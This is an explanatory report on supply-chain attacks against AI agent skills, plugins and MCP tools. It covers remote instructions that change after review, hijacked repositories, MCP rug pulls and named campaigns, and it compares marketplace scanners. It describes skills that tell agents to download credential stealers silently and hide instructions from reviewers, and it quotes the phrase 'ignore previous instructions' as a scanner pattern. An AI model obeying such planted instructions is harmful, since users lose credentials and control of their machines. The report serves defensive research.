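Let *F* be the skill file and *R*(*t*) the text that the address returns at time *t*. The reviewer sees *F* and, at most, *R*(*t*₁). The agent later acts on *F* together with *R*(*t*₂). Pinning works as designed, because the hash confirms that *F* hasn't changed. It doesn't help here, because the hash can't show whether *R*(*t*₂) differs from *R*(*t*₁).

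Rechecking the page periodically gives an attacker less time but doesn't prevent an attack. If a marketplace opens every link once a day, an attacker can change the page just after one check and restore it before the next. Moltbook's agents would have read at least five such pages in that time.

Amazon's Alexa voice assistant had this problem years earlier. Amazon reviews each Alexa skill, a voice application, before listing it, but the program that produces the skill's answers usually runs on a server that the developer chooses and can change. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lentzsch and colleagues of 90,194 Alexa skills, which found that developers could change this program after approval. The study also found weak vetting and incomplete disclosure of permissions. A changed Alexa skill could mislead users or ask them for personal information,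 but it could get that information only through conversation. A coding agent may already be able to read the user's files and run commands, so changed instructions can do more damage. The author of an agent skill can also point it to a server owned by a third party who has never dealt with the marketplace.

### What a reviewer can learn from an address

Reviewing a link to an ordinary web address does not guarantee what it will later return. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic warns in its documentation that skills that fetch content from outside addresses are risky because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

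Reviewing the link can still be worthwhile. A reviewer can find out who controls the address today instead of guessing, as a scanner did in the April audit of AIR's skill. The reviewer can also check what the skill tells the agent to do with the page. "Read this page for the list of color options" gives the page's owner much less power than "install whatever this page requires and don't bother the user". Both facts help the reviewer judge how much harm a later change could do.

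The claim is false for an address tied to fixed content. If the skill includes a hash with the link, and the agent's software refuses any page that does not match it, then *R*(*t*₂) must equal *R*(*t*₁) or the agent gets nothing. A link to a documentation file at a particular Git commit comes close to this, provided the software verifies the commit and doesn't just trust the hosting site. The reviewer must also read every page in the chain, because a fixed page can direct the agent to one that is not fixed.

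### How many skills rely on outside text

Estimates range from about 3 percent of skills to about half, mostly because the people counting have counted different things.

| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub | Remote instructions, code or settings that could control the agent while it runs | 2.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub | Fetching third-party content, such as web pages or forum posts | 17.7% |
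| PromptArmor | 1,046,413 from several marketplaces | Any outside web address | 49.9% |
| PromptArmor | The same | An address of documentation or reference material | 7.8% |
| PromptArmor | The same | A placeholder or example address | 6.2% |

The 2.9 percent, about 116 skills on OpenClaw's marketplace ClawHub, is the closest match to Moltbook's heartbeat. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found the same pattern in 21 percent of the 76 skills they had confirmed as malicious, or about 16. So malicious skills use remote instructions far more often than others, but most skills that use them were not confirmed as malicious. Two of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh had the pattern.

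The 17.7 percent covers skills that treat outside text as material to work on. For example, a skill that summarizes a forum has to read its posts, so even if the skill's author is honest, an attacker can post a message there for the agent to find. This is ordinary prompt injection, and the attacker needs only permission to post, not control over the skill or the website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate both patterns as a medium risk because each exposes the user to attack without showing that anyone intends one.

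PromptArmor, which sells vetting of skills and other AI products, gives an upper limit because it counts any link in a skill, even one the agent would never open. But a skill like AIR's would have looked harmless in this data too, as one of the 82,084 that cite documentation. PromptArmor also found that about 46 percent of the listings it gathered were duplicates, so the same bad link can appear in many listings.

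### Look-alike, placeholder and expired domains

AIR owned its look-alike domain from the start, so an alert reviewer could have caught it. Placeholder and expired domains are harder to catch, because the skill's author may have meant no harm and an attacker may register the domain after the review.

The body that oversees internet names has reserved example.com and a few other domains for use as examples in documentation, and nobody can register them. Many writers have used third-party[.]com in the same way, but it was never reserved. The Hacker News' *Placeholder third-party[.]com Referenced Across 1,700+ Repositories Now Serves Malicious Content* (2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found the site showing Windows users a fake security check, which had been there since at least June 2026. The check placed a command on their clipboard and asked them to paste and run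 it. More than 1,700 public GitHub repositories mention the domain, including some with agent skills and documentation for MCP servers.

Visitors with a Mac saw only an error message with instructions to come back with a Windows PC. So the text at an address can depend on who requests it as well as when. A reviewer with a Mac could open the link at the same moment as a user's agent on Windows and see a different page. Repeated checks would not solve this unless the website saw no difference between the checker and the agent.

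Two days after that report, Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, gave broader figures from Manifold, which this time had observed the redirects on Macs. Placeholder domains that sent some visitors to scams appeared in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 skills. PromptArmor found placeholder or example addresses in far more skills (65,269), but its total may include reserved domains, which are safe.

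These figures show how many files contain a bad address, but an agent has no reason to open most of those addresses. The fake security check was also aimed at people rather than agents. An agent might open the address if it tries out an example exactly as written, but neither report describes an agent being harmed this way. Replacing such addresses with example.com takes almost no effort, so authors have little reason to wait for proof of harm.

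When a legitimate owner stops paying for a domain, the registration lapses and anybody can buy the name while old links still point to it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on a study which found that the vast majority of parked domains, mostly expired or dormant names and misspellings of popular ones, now redirected visitors to sites that push scams and malware. Here too, the result varied with the visitor. A look-alike of an FBI website showed one visitor a harmless page and sent another, who was on a phone, to deceptive content.

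An agent can reach an expired domain even if no skill mentions it. *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes, in Russian, a second study that AIR published in October 2026. AIR ran about 2,000 searches typical of AI assistants and examined about 6,500 websites that came up. It found 36 domains, or about one site in 180, that nobody owned any more but that the search engine still returned. Two of them appeared for common programming questions. An attacker could register one of these domains, publish instructions there and wait for agents to find them. AIR gave no evidence that anyone had done this on a large scale.

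### Do agents need live documentation?

Software changes after a model's training ends, so an agent that relies on its memory may call functions that no longer exist. This was the stated reason in AIR's skill for sending the agent to a web page. A copy of the documentation stored in the skill would be safer from tampering, but it would go out of date, and an old installation guide may recommend a version with known security holes. Banning all outside reading would also make agents much less useful, since they could no longer check the news or look up an error message.

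Genuine documentation can also be unsafe. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which summarizes their contents for language models. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. On 120 of the sites, such a file pointed to at least one software package or domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server. A few dozen more responses followed, and according to the records, agents including Claude, Codex and Hermes had installed the packages.

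The companies had published those files on their own websites, and no attacker had tampered with them. Even a rule limiting agents to official documentation would have allowed agents to read the files. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that agents can treat everything they read as an instruction, while almost none of it has the "integrity guarantees we apply to actual code".

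Agents can read live pages without following instructions in them, if the people who build skills and agents keep instructions separate from reference material. The author of AIR's skill could have specified the exact library and version to install, with its hash, and used the website only to document how the library works. A changed page could still have given the agent bad advice about Stitch, but a request to install something else would have contradicted the skill. Since models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data, the agent's software should enforce the separation, for instance by blocking any installation the skill did not list or by asking the user first. These checks make setup less smooth, and users who see many approval requests may accept them without reading, but this is still better than telling the agent to handle installation without asking the user.

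The harm also depends on the agent's permissions. Antipov notes that after reading a malicious page, an assistant that only summarizes what it finds may give a wrong answer, while one that can run commands may run the attacker's code. An agent could therefore do its open-ended reading in a session without access to passwords or the command line.

Live text is much harder to justify for standing instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to make skills fully self-contained, avoid regularly checking an address for further agent input, and leave updates to the marketplace. Moltbook's agents needed new posts every few hours, but they didn't need new rules for taking part that often. Moltbook could have put those rules in the installed skill and changed them through reviewed releases, or at least signed ones if agents had to pick up changes on a schedule. The posts would still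 have carried a risk of prompt injection, but the website's owner could no longer have commanded every agent directly.

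## How do trusted skills, plugins and tools get replaced by malicious versions?

Moltbook's heartbeat and AIR's landing-page skill both relied on a web page outside the installed skill. An attacker can also change the skill itself, or a plugin or tool, after people have come to trust it. Sometimes the publisher plans this from the start, and sometimes an attacker takes over the publisher's account or someone else claims a repository name the publisher has given up. The user sees the same name in each case, but the defenses differ.

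### The Paperclip skills

In August 2026 Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, described a publisher who copied another tool's skills and waited before changing them. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, on 2 July someone using the GitHub name karli-paperclip set up a look-alike web domain and GitHub organization and copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills. By 5 July the copied skills had begun collecting installs on the skills.sh marketplace, and their text was still identical to the original.

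On 11 July the attacker added a file of setup instructions in seven places. The file described the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported one and warned agents away from the genuine package. It also directed them to download and run a program from the attacker's server. On a Mac or Linux machine, this program searched 127 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent the attacker what it found.

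The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and an agent would open the setup file only if it had to install or start Paperclip. Some skills sent the agent to another skill, which pointed to the setup file. A reviewer who read only one SKILL.md could therefore have missed the attack.

Zenity Labs found the skills on 1 August, while running a large batch of skills in a test environment to see what they did. It saw the attacker's server deliver the program and saw the program collect credentials. It then worked out the timeline from the repository's history, marketplace records and Internet Archive captures.

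By 2 August the family's counters on skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs in total, but Zenity does not know how many people that represents. The skills shared a repository, and several had counters near 300,000. If each installation raised the counters of all six skills that Zenity saw trending, there were about 280,000 installations. The number of people would be lower still if some users installed the skills more than once. Installation alone also had no effect until an agent opened the setup file or ran the altered program.

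The harmless period mainly helped the attacker reach later users. On the day the skills turned malicious, they were eighth on the marketplace's trending list, which showed 46,600 installs across the family of skills. Most of the 1.7 million installs therefore came afterwards. Someone who had copied a skill before 11 July would have kept the harmless text until the next update.

The attacker also published two Python packages containing versions of the same credential stealer. Defenders spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still have to delete their installed copies themselves.

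A malicious skill can also replace a trusted one on the user's machine. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a skill, also found by Zenity, that replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills with an imitation.

### Stolen accounts

An attacker who steals a publisher's account gets an existing audience immediately, as the npm attackers did. Some cases of this kind are included in the totals for TrojanPony, a campaign that AIR reported in November 2026. AIR linked 487 GitHub repositories to it, but most had never been trustworthy. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) gives the breakdown:

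| Type of repository | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Surviving copies of malicious skills | 413 |
| Repositories tied to a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
| Legitimate developers' repositories that attackers had broken into | 20 |
| Fraudulent AI desktop applications | 3 |

Only the 20 legitimate repositories, about 4 percent of the total, clearly fit the stolen-account route. The fake skills imitated popular ones and kept their functions, so users had little reason to suspect them. On Windows, they used a genuine, digitally signed updater to load the malware. A report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), adds that the attackers stole developers' credentials and then infected other software projects. The attackers may therefore have used the fake skills to steal the logins for the 20 break-ins.

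### Repositories that someone else can claim

A GitHub repository's address contains its owner's username. If the owner changes that username, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, and the old username becomes available. CraftedSignal (2026) explains that an attacker can register it and create a repository with the same name under it. Anyone who installs a skill from the old address then receives the attacker's files. The attacker doesn't need the owner's password, and the owner may not notice because the real repository still works at its new address.

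In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. They found seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could take over. These repositories supplied 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

The risk depends on whether a marketplace stores its skills itself. ClawHub does, so claiming an old GitHub name doesn't change what it delivers. Skills.sh and another marketplace, SkillsDirectory, list skills that remain in outside repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues also found that 21,800 skills in marketplace indexes were no longer in the repositories the indexes pointed to. Most of these were probably moved or deleted, but an index can fall far behind the files it lists.

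AIR gives much higher figures for the same general route. Its *Plugin4Shell* summarizes the company's earlier SkillJacking study of 925 skills already in use that could be hijacked through their repositories. The summary reports 134,000 affected agents, or about 145 per skill, but does not explain how AIR counted them or whether "affected" means that they had the skill installed or that they would have received a changed version. AIR sells a vetted marketplace. The academic study is good evidence that the route exists, but it does not confirm the scale AIR reports.

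Older package managers had the same weakness. The security company Checkmarx found a way around GitHub's protection for the old names of popular repositories. This flaw had exposed more than 10,000 Go, Swift and PHP packages. GitHub fixed it, but its protection evidently didn't cover the seven skill repositories. A marketplace could also record the permanent numeric ID that GitHub gives each repository. A recreated repository gets a new ID, so the marketplace could suspend a listing when the ID changes, until someone has checked it.

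Skills sometimes include commands to install packages that no one has ever registered. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, describes an npm package name that a language model invented and that appeared in install instructions for agents in 237 GitHub repositories. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 and published an empty package. It soon received downloads, some from agents following the copied instructions.

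### MCP tools that change after approval

In an MCP rug pull, a server's operator waits until the user has approved a tool, then changes its description or behavior. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) explains that this works because the agent's software typically remembers that the user approved a tool by that name, but does not compare the tool's full definition with the approved one before each use.

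The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark service, though Postmark had not published it. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that the package's first 15 versions had behaved normally, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The attack required changing only the tool's code, not its description.

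ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, is a proposed extension to MCP. A provider would sign each tool's definition, which includes its name, description, input format, version and permissions. After the user approved the tool, the agent's software would store the version number and a hash of the definition. It would then run these checks when it encountered the tool again:

1. It verifies the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
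2. If the version number is the same, it compares the hashes. A different hash means that the provider changed the definition without issuing a new version, so the software asks the user to approve the tool again.
3. If the version is newer, it also asks for approval.
4. If the version is older, a policy set in advance determines whether to allow it, warn the user or block it.

This would stop a provider from silently rewriting a description. Changes to the code behind the description are harder to detect, and Bhatt and colleagues propose adding a hash of the server's formal interface specification. However, that specification covers only the requests a server accepts and the answers it returns, so the server could send an extra copy of an email without changing either. A dishonest provider can also sign a malicious definition, which leaves the decision to the user. An approval prompt would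 be much more useful if it showed which words had changed, since many people will accept a bare notice of a new version.

### Automatic updates

Whether automatic updates are on determines how quickly a changed plugin reaches existing users. Cursor's marketplace and most official Claude Code marketplaces have them on by default. With automatic updates off, users keep the old version of a hijacked plugin for longer, but they also miss security fixes.

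One skill on ClawHub set up a daily job that updated OpenClaw and every installed skill, then sent the user a summary of the changes. If a user had skills from 20 authors, an attacker who took over any one of those authors' accounts could reach the user's agent within a day. The user would receive the summary only after the changes were installed.

### Treating each update as a new submission

A marketplace can check every update as though the skill were new, so that trust in one version doesn't carry over to the next. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) tested this approach in a framework built around 327 harmless public skills. Its five types of malicious update asked for extra permissions, added hidden instructions, replaced a tool with a more powerful one, brought in a compromised dependency, or came from someone posing as the publisher.

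The defense first used fixed rules to verify the publisher and restrict the packages a skill could import. It then converted the old and new instructions into vectors (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and flagged the update if the two vectors were too far apart.

This process caught 92.5 percent of the malicious updates but also flagged 37 percent of the harmless ones. The comparison system had no checks and accepted every update, so by design it let all the malicious ones through. If a marketplace received 1,000 updates and 10 were malicious, the process would flag about nine of the malicious ones and 366 of the harmless ones. Reviewers would therefore look at about 40 harmless updates for every malicious one they found.

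Both kinds of error occur because vector distance measures how much the meaning of the instructions has changed overall, not whether the change is dangerous. Badhe and Tiwari attribute the misses to subtle added instructions and many of the false alarms to ordinary restructuring. For example, one added sentence about where to send a file may barely move the vector. If the system compares each version only with the one before it, an attacker could spread a large change over several small updates. Comparing every version with the first approved one would prevent this, but it would flag more skills that have changed legitimately over the years.

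The marketplace also has to receive each update before users do. A marketplace that only links to the latest files in an outside repository cannot hold back a change, so it would have to host the files itself or pin each listing to a version it had reviewed.

### An attacker who can try again

A check that misses 7.5 percent of malicious updates offers limited protection if an attacker can submit as many as they like. If each malicious update has a chance *p* of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.075, this is about 54 percent after 10 attempts and 79 percent after 20.

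The 7.5 percent miss rate is uncertain because Badhe and Tiwari do not report how many updates they tested. The smallest sample that gives this rate is 40 updates, with three missed. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20 percent, and the chance of success within ten attempts would range from 23 to 89 percent.

The attempts are also unlikely to be independent. The distance between two fixed texts is the same every time it's measured, so an attacker who resubmits a rejected update unchanged should be rejected again.

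An attacker who revises the update can do much better than 54 percent. The system's misses came from added instructions, so an attacker would choose that method. If the five types had equal shares of the test, the miss rate for added instructions would have been 37.5 percent, and at least one of ten independent attempts of that type would get through 99 percent of the time. When the checking software is public, as it is for the Cisco scanner that Holzbauer and colleagues used, attackers can also test updates privately and submit only a version that has already passed.

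How a marketplace responds to a rejected update also affects how many times an attacker can try. Snyk (2026) reports that ClawHub removed a malicious skill called clawhub, which had 7,743 downloads, on 3 February 2026. Later that day, one of Snyk's engineers found a renamed copy. That attacker could try again, but only under a name that had not built up those downloads. Someone attacking through updates needs to keep the trusted name, so if a marketplace bans publishers after one confirmed malicious update, the attacker can fail only once per name. However, the marketplace cannot ban everyone whose update it flags when it also flags more than a third of honest updates. Unless a person examines each rejected update, an attacker can pass for an honest author whose rewrite was wrongly flagged, and submit another version.

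## How many published skills are malicious, and can scanners find them?

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about one in 600 to one in six. These estimates cover different marketplaces in different weeks and use different standards of proof. The share of malicious skills in a marketplace affects how much work its reviewers face and how seriously users should take its warnings.

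### Why the counts differ

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports the best-known figure. The company audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early February 2026 and found that 341, or 12 percent, were malicious. An OpenClaw agent took part in the audit and narrates the report, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, so the 12 percent mostly reflects how much one attacker had uploaded. By 16 February, Koi's count had more than doubled to 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8 percent.

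Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an even higher estimate from the same period. The antivirus company Bitdefender reported malicious payloads in about 17 percent of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed in the marketplace's first few weeks. The Chinese security company Antiy later counted 1,184 malicious skills over ClawHub's whole history. That total can include skills ClawHub has since removed, so dividing it by the number listed on one day would exaggerate the risk. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Acronis, another security company, counted more than 575. These totals probably overlap, so adding them would count many skills twice.

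*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate in a much larger collection, confirming 157 of 98,380 skills as malicious, or 0.16 percent. The researchers gathered the skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills on GitHub. Fixed rules and a language model flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran all of these in an isolated environment, where 762 did something that warranted a closer look, and two researchers then reviewed each of the 762 independently. They counted a skill as malicious only if it did something harmful, such as stealing credentials, and its design pointed to intentional abuse rather than a mistake. The source of the skills also matters, because an index of GitHub picks up many ordinary developers' files, whereas ClawHub was the target of a mass upload.

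Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* falls in between, with 76 of 3,984 skills (1.9 percent) confirmed as malicious. Snyk published within days of Koi, but it confirmed each case by hand, and ClawHub may already have removed many of the skills Koi had reported. At least eight of Snyk's confirmed cases were still on ClawHub when Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their report.

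| Source | Skills examined | Date | Basis for calling a skill malicious | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the first weeks | Early 2026 | A malicious payload | About 17% |
| Koi | All 2,857 on ClawHub | Early February 2026 | A researcher validated each finding | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 16 February 2026 | Continued scanning | 824 (about 7.7%) |
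| Snyk | 3,984 | Early February 2026 | Confirmation by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two indexes | January 2026 | Behavior in a test run, then two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |

Counts of skills with warnings are even higher. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least one critical security issue in 13.4 percent of skills, seven times the share they confirmed as malicious. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that flagged 26.1 percent of skills as potentially risky. These counts include careless work by honest developers, so they do not measure how many skills are attacks.

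The figure of 157 could be too high or too low. Liu and colleagues call it a lower bound. They rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and about 2 percent were attacks that unfold over several sessions. At that rate, they missed about 80 malicious skills. Another 93 percent of the sample contained what they call dormant triggers, which did not activate during the 60-second test. If a tenth of the skills with dormant triggers were malicious, the total would more than triple. Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that had not looked suspicious.

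Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, read the same 157 skills and agreed that only 95 were malicious. They judged 34 harmless and left out the other 28, which were either risky but well meant or unclear in purpose. By their standard, the rate would be about 0.1 percent. Liu and colleagues point out that the two registries removed all 157 after hearing from them, but a cautious registry might also remove a skill that is only risky.

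Duplicates also inflate some totals. Yang and colleagues also used MalSkillBench, a public test collection that includes 703 malicious skills from real marketplaces. Only 193 of those were left after they removed duplicates within and between their datasets.

### ClawHavoc and the other early attacks

Most ClawHavoc skills contained instructions for installing malware rather than the malware itself. According to Koi, they had professional-looking documentation whose list of prerequisites told the user to install a helper program first. The Windows program came in a password-protected archive, so automatic scanners could not look inside. Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing page. The command installed Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to collect saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and SSH keys.

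The campaign included 111 skills for cryptocurrency users, 57 for YouTube and 28 that claimed to keep software up to date. Another 29 had names close to "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped it.

The six skills outside the campaign were harder to spot. Two searched a prediction market as promised, but one line among hundreds of lines of working code gave the attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. A weather skill read the agent's settings file, where users keep their keys, and sent it to an outside address.

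Liu and colleagues found that most of the harmful elements in malicious skills were written in prose. They labeled 632 such elements in 157 malicious skills, with 84 percent in SKILL.md files and less than 9 percent in executable code. The skills fell mainly into two groups. In 110 of them, the attacker downloaded and ran outside code, usually to steal credentials, without trying to override the agent's other instructions. In 16, the attacker tried to override those instructions but did not download code. A single attacker, who used a template to impersonate well-known brands, produced more than half of the 157 skills.

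VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, also saw this wave. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that the service had analyzed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills by 2 February and found hundreds with malicious traits. By October, the series had covered 35,878 submitted skills, according to VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). People and marketplaces choose what to submit, so the malicious share of this collection would not apply to any one marketplace.

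Skill authors can hide instructions in files that a marketplace doesn't display. Corbridge's *Update #40* describes a demonstration skill called "What would Elon do?", which offered critiques in the style of Elon Musk. Its ClawHub page showed only the SKILL.md file, which read like marketing copy. The instructions that mattered were in a second file. Authors can also hide text in HTML comments, which don't appear when a website formats the file but remain in the text the model receives.

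### TrojanPony

Unlike most of the ClawHavoc skills, the fake skills in the TrojanPony campaign included the malware itself. The attacker had been publishing them since July as improved versions of popular skills. A renamed copy of Notepad++'s signed updater loaded the malware.

ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) explains the infection. One skill started the renamed updater during installation, and another started it every time the agent used the skill's main function. The updater loaded a malicious library from its own folder, because Windows programs often search there first. The library set Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to ignore certain folders. It then installed a trojan called MopsStealer, which survives restarts and downloads more components, including one that steals credentials.

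Only 20 of the campaign's 487 repositories were hijacked legitimate ones, and all 20 belonged to one developer. The attacker used a stolen token to change them. Fake popularity probably helped the rest. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and IT之家 reports that the researchers suspected the attacker had inflated the count.

On 29 November, skills.sh still listed one of the fake skills. *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn) reports that the skill's page showed it had passed all three of the site's scanners, which are run by Gen, Socket and Snyk. Nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal. ThreatRoundup advises users to be suspicious of any skill that includes a Windows program or library, and that rule would have flagged this one.

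### How scanners reach a verdict

Scanners use three main methods, often in combination.

Static rules look for known patterns in a skill's files without running anything. A rule might match a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", or code that reads a password file. Some scanners also trace data through a script to check whether it sends data from a password file over the network. Rules are fast and give the same result every time, but an attacker can phrase a malicious request in endless ways, and a list of patterns covers only some.

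In a model-based review, a language model reads the skill and reports anything suspicious, with a severity rating. Cisco's skill-scanner combines the model's findings with those from its rules, and the model can add a finding or raise its severity but cannot remove one. NVIDIA's skillspector adds a second round, in which a model rereads the files and discards findings it cannot confirm. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses an agent that gathers background, audits the code and then reviews its own findings. The community tool skill-vetter is itself a skill that guides a coding agent through an inspection. All of these models read text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can aim text at the reviewing model as well as at the eventual user's agent.

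Unit 42 built a related scanner that uses a model to compare what a skill claims to do with what its code and instructions actually do, rather than to give an opinion of the skill. The scanner describes both using the same list of 29 capabilities, so a skill that claims to format text but also reads credentials would stand out. This addresses the incomplete declarations that Li and colleagues described.

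The third method is to run the skill in a sandbox and record what happens. Liu and colleagues planted fake keys, logged network traffic and file changes, and ran each skill three to five times with model-written inputs. If a skill sends a fake key to an unknown server, that is nearly conclusive evidence that it is malicious. However, this method only catches skills that misbehave during the test. Liu and colleagues' test lasted 60 seconds and used Linux, so it would have missed a Windows program like TrojanPony's updater.

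All three methods judge the skill as it is on the day of the scan, which helped AIR's landing-page skill pass.

### How the scanners performed in tests

Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, testing six scanners on 1,477 skills (886 malicious and 591 harmless) from seven collections. They ran the model-based scanners with three language models, so the results below include ranges.

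| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub's own rule engine | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skill-scanner | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skillspector | Rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and a model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| skillspector | Rules and a model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
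| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter | Agent | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

Models helped most with attacks written in plain language. In one collection of mostly such attacks, skill-scanner's rules alone caught 7.5 percent of the malicious skills, and adding a model raised this to 96.8 percent. Skill-vetter, which no marketplace in the study used, had the best overall result when run with Qwen3.6, a model small enough to run on the researchers' own machines. It caught 93 percent of malicious skills and flagged 6.3 percent of harmless ones.

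A more expensive model did not reliably improve the results. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter caught slightly more attacks but flagged 30.8 percent of harmless skills, and checking each skill cost about 51 cents instead of a tenth of a cent. At the lower price, a marketplace could check all 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' collection for about $114.

Yang and colleagues then examined 2,790 findings behind the scanners' false alarms, and 36 percent concerned access to credentials or local settings. For example, a skill that makes phone calls was flagged because it sent its key to the company that had issued the key, which is how it logs in. Another skill told the agent to go on to its third phase without asking the user, and a scanner flagged this as an attempt to get around permissions. AIR's landing-page skill also told the agent not to bother the user, but as part of an attack, so the wording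 of such an instruction is not enough to show whether a skill is malicious.

In most of the attacks they missed, the agent-based scanners identified the malicious behavior but then classified it as harmless or outside their task. This happened in 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses and 151 of skill-vetter's 177. These errors may be easier to fix than failures to identify the behavior at all. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address them, and its average score improved in eight of nine test settings.

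Results also depend heavily on where the test skills come from. MalSkillBench has 4,000 harmless skills and 3,944 malicious ones, but 3,241 of the malicious ones were built for the benchmark. Built examples tend to follow a few designs and to differ clearly from harmless skills. The scanners did worse and less consistently on the skills that Liu and colleagues had found in real registries. AI-Infra-Guard's F1 score there was 0.79 with one model and 0.16 with another. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a scanner catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct. That collection is unusually hard, though, because Liu and colleagues had classed all of its harmless skills as malicious.

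Scanners also give different results for the skills on a working marketplace. Yang and colleagues collected the published audits of about 85,000 ClawHub skills. NVIDIA's scanner reported at least one problem of high severity or worse in 50.4 percent of them, compared with 28.0 percent for Tencent's. NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing 45.8 percent of the skills.

That last figure suggests that the test results understate how often the scanner flags harmless skills. Even if 10 percent of ClawHub's skills were malicious, more than Koi found in mid-February, and the NVIDIA scanner caught all of them, it would still have advised against about 40 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 7 to 22 percent in the test. ClawHub may run the scanner with different settings, but harmless published skills may also look more suspicious than the ones in test collections.

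A small test by the firm Workloft had a similar result. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, used only the rules in NVIDIA's scanner on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 findings of high or critical severity, excluding thousands of hits from one rule on bundled npm packages. None revealed anything malicious, and 269 were false positives. Some of these came from skills that quoted a well-known attack phrase to tell the agent to ignore it. The same scanner blocked nine of ten malicious skills that the firm wrote as a test, so it was useful as a check before installation, provided someone had time to review its findings.

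### When almost every skill is harmless

Even if a scanner has low error rates, most of the skills it flags can be harmless. Let *p* be the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the share of malicious skills the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless skills it flags. The share of flagged skills that are malicious is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Liu and colleagues found 157 malicious skills among 98,380. A scanner that catches 95 percent of malicious skills and flags 5 percent of harmless ones, which is slightly better than the best scanner in the test, would catch 149 of the 157. It would also flag about 4,911 of the 98,223 harmless skills, so only one in 34 flagged skills would be malicious. Reviewing all of the roughly 5,060 flagged skills at ten minutes each would take more than 840 hours.

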